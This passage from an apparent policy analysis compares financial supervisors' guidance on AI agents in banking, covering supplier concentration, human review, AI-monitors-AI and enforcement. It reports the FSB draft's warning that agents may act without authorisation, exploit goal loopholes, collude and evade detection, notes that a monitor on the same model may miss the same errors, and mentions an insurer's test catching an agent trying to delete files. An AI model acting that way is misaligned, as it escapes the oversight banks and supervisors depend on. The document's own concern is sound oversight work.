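A third danger is that many firms depend on the same models or suppliers. Suppose five banks run their payment agents on one company's model, and each names the same rival model as its backup. Each bank's plan looks fine to an examiner. But if the first model fails, all five banks switch to the second at once, and it may not have the capacity to serve them.

The FSB's draft describes this problem well, including the possibility that similar models make firms sell the same assets in a crisis. But its practices are for individual firms, and a bank can't see its competitors' backup plans. In its *Response to Consultation*, Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, calls the FSB's list of risks comprehensive "at the level of the individual institution".

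GFMA, which represents large banks, argues that the official sector should treat dependence on a few AI suppliers as a risk to the whole system and not leave individual firms to manage it. The argument is correct, though this approach would also suit GFMA's members. The FSB's practices could still help indirectly, because a supervisor would need a record of each firm's suppliers to map these dependencies.

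The last kind of danger comes from the AI systems themselves. The FSB's draft warns that agents may take illegal or unauthorised actions, exploit loopholes in their goals, collude with other agents and find new ways to avoid detection by security software. It suggests giving agents as few permissions as possible and keeping them away from other systems until the bank is confident the agents are safe. These measures can contain an agent inside a bank, but they don't make the underlying model safer for its other users.

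### Whether human review works

All three texts include human oversight, but some supervisors doubt how much it can do. In May 2026, officials from the Bank of England and the FSB questioned having a person review AI decisions and suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*).

If the payment agent handles 20,000 payments a day and a person needs a minute to check each, the bank needs 48 people checking for seven hours a day. If one payment in 1,000 is wrong, each checker sees a mistake about every two and a half days, so they are unlikely to stay alert. Insurers' usual answer about AI, that a human is in the loop, is therefore not very informative without a record of what that human has caught.

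The FSB similarly says in its June draft that real-time human monitoring of agents becomes impractical as firms use more of them. It suggests checking for reviewers who approve everything an agent recommends, rewarding staff for the quality of their reviews, and using AI to monitor AI, with people responding to the alerts.

Some banks may soon have little choice but to use AI to monitor AI. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that JPMorgan's chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, spoke of deploying agents in 2026 that can run on their own for hours. He added that longer-running agents were not yet ready for corporate use because of security concerns.

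AI monitoring may be less effective when the monitor runs on the same model as the agent it checks. If an agent misses 10% of fraudulent invoices and an independent monitor also misses 10%, only 1% get past both. With a shared model, both may miss the same invoices, and then up to 10% get through. None of the twelve provisions in the table calls for a bank to use a different model for monitoring, although the FSB's draft recommends comparing a system's output with that of models that take a different approach.

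Accountability also has limits. American Banker asks whether a bank could name the person responsible for every agent in its critical processes without first making a phone call. Naming someone gives that person a good reason to pay for better controls, but it doesn't stop an agent from making a wrong payment overnight.

GFMA wants the FSB to avoid wording that could require human oversight of every AI use, and prefers automated checks for low-risk uses. That seems reasonable for an agent that sorts internal documents. For payments, human approval is probably best reserved for the few that are large, unusual or hard to reverse. The FSB and the OCC both allow this approach, so they disagree with GFMA less than the headlines suggest.

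### Paperwork or safety

Critics of this kind of guidance say it produces documents instead of tests. The FSB's draft partly supports them. It lists ten kinds of information that a firm's record of an AI use can include, and only one is the results of testing and monitoring. The consultancy RGP's *Response to Consultation* found the discussion of risks "far thinner" than the discussion of benefits, which came with detailed case studies. That matters because a firm learns more from a detailed account of a failure than from a bullet point saying failures can happen.

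The draft describes a case in which testing changed a firm's decision. A large international bank had built a machine learning model for its trading business and expected it to beat the existing model, which did not use AI. Tests showed that the new model wasn't consistently better and that its training data did not represent the data it would receive in use, so the bank postponed it and kept the old one. The life insurer whose tests caught an agent trying to delete files is a second example. Because the FSB chose both cases, they show that testing can work but don't show how often firms do it.

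More than 100 organisations and individuals responded to the draft, according to the FSB (2026). GRIP's *Industry bodies broadly approve of FSB responsible AI adoption proposals* reports that the American Bankers Association and the Institute of International Finance generally supported the draft's non-prescriptive approach, and UK Finance (2026) expressed "broad support". The large developers of frontier models do not appear on the list of respondents, at least under their own names, although banks depend on them for much of the information that the FSB wants firms to keep.

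GFMA attached conditions to its support in its detailed comments. It wanted the FSB to present AI inventories kept in dedicated software, detailed documentation and named cyber security frameworks as examples rather than supervisory expectations. It also wanted business units to test low-risk systems without a separate risk team. The FSB suggests using contracts to get information from suppliers, but GFMA's strongest point is that banks may lack the bargaining power to do so.

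Industry approval suggests that banks expect few new costs from the guidance. It doesn't prove that the guidance is weak, since good guidance can also save firms money. The FSB added material on documentation and suppliers to the final version, so it did not simply give way to the industry.

The best defence of the guidance is that supervisors already have the powers they need. An examiner who wants to see a kill switch work can ask for a demonstration during an ordinary inspection, and the guidance is a reminder to ask. Supervisors can also revise guidance quickly. The OCC published its framework, which it calls a "living document", less than seven months after the American agencies left generative AI out of their model risk guidance. The FSB also plans to update its practices.

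This defence is persuasive as long as examiners use their powers. But supervisors can weaken guidance as quickly as they improve it, as the replacement of SR 11-7 showed. The defence also assumes that an examiner can tell a good answer from a bad one. To help with that, the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements is building a prototype, Project Noor, with supervisors from Hong Kong, the United Kingdom and Saudi Arabia. It should let supervisors check for themselves how a bank's AI model reaches its decisions.

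### What supervisors have done so far

American examiners started asking about AI before the OCC's framework existed. Tolomia (2026) reports in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* that by mid-2026 the OCC and the Federal Reserve had made AI part of every routine bank examination, with detailed questions about governance, suppliers and kill switches. So a bank may have to explain how it would stop an AI agent, even though no American guidance requires it to be able to stop one.

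Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) describes a report in which the OCC supported banks' "measured approach" to generative and agentic AI. Banks were using these tools mostly to improve productivity and customer service, with people still involved.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published examples of good and poor AI practice in October 2026. It drew them from its supervisory work, talks with firms and a programme in which firms test AI with the FCA's support. Such examples are useful because they show firms what a supervisor objects to.

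An Australian review from October 2024 is one of the few to include numbers. The securities regulator, ASIC, looked at 624 uses of AI at 23 financial firms and found that nearly half of the firms were using AI without policies that considered fairness or bias towards consumers.

Penalties are a stricter test of whether a firm faces consequences for failing to follow the guidance. No authority could yet base a penalty on the three texts, but American authorities have punished similar failures under older laws.

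In January 2025 the SEC fined the investment manager Two Sigma $90 million. The firm had known for years about weaknesses in its computer investment models but had not fixed them, and an employee had changed some of the models without permission. Two Sigma also repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts. The case was about access to the models, and the FSB now suggests controlling access for AI agents.

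In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle a case brought by the attorney general of Massachusetts, who is not a financial supervisor. She alleged that Earnest had not tested its AI lending model for unfair effects on Black, Hispanic and immigrant applicants. The settlement legally requires Earnest to set up written AI governance and test its models, steps that most lenders can still treat as good practice rather than a legal duty.
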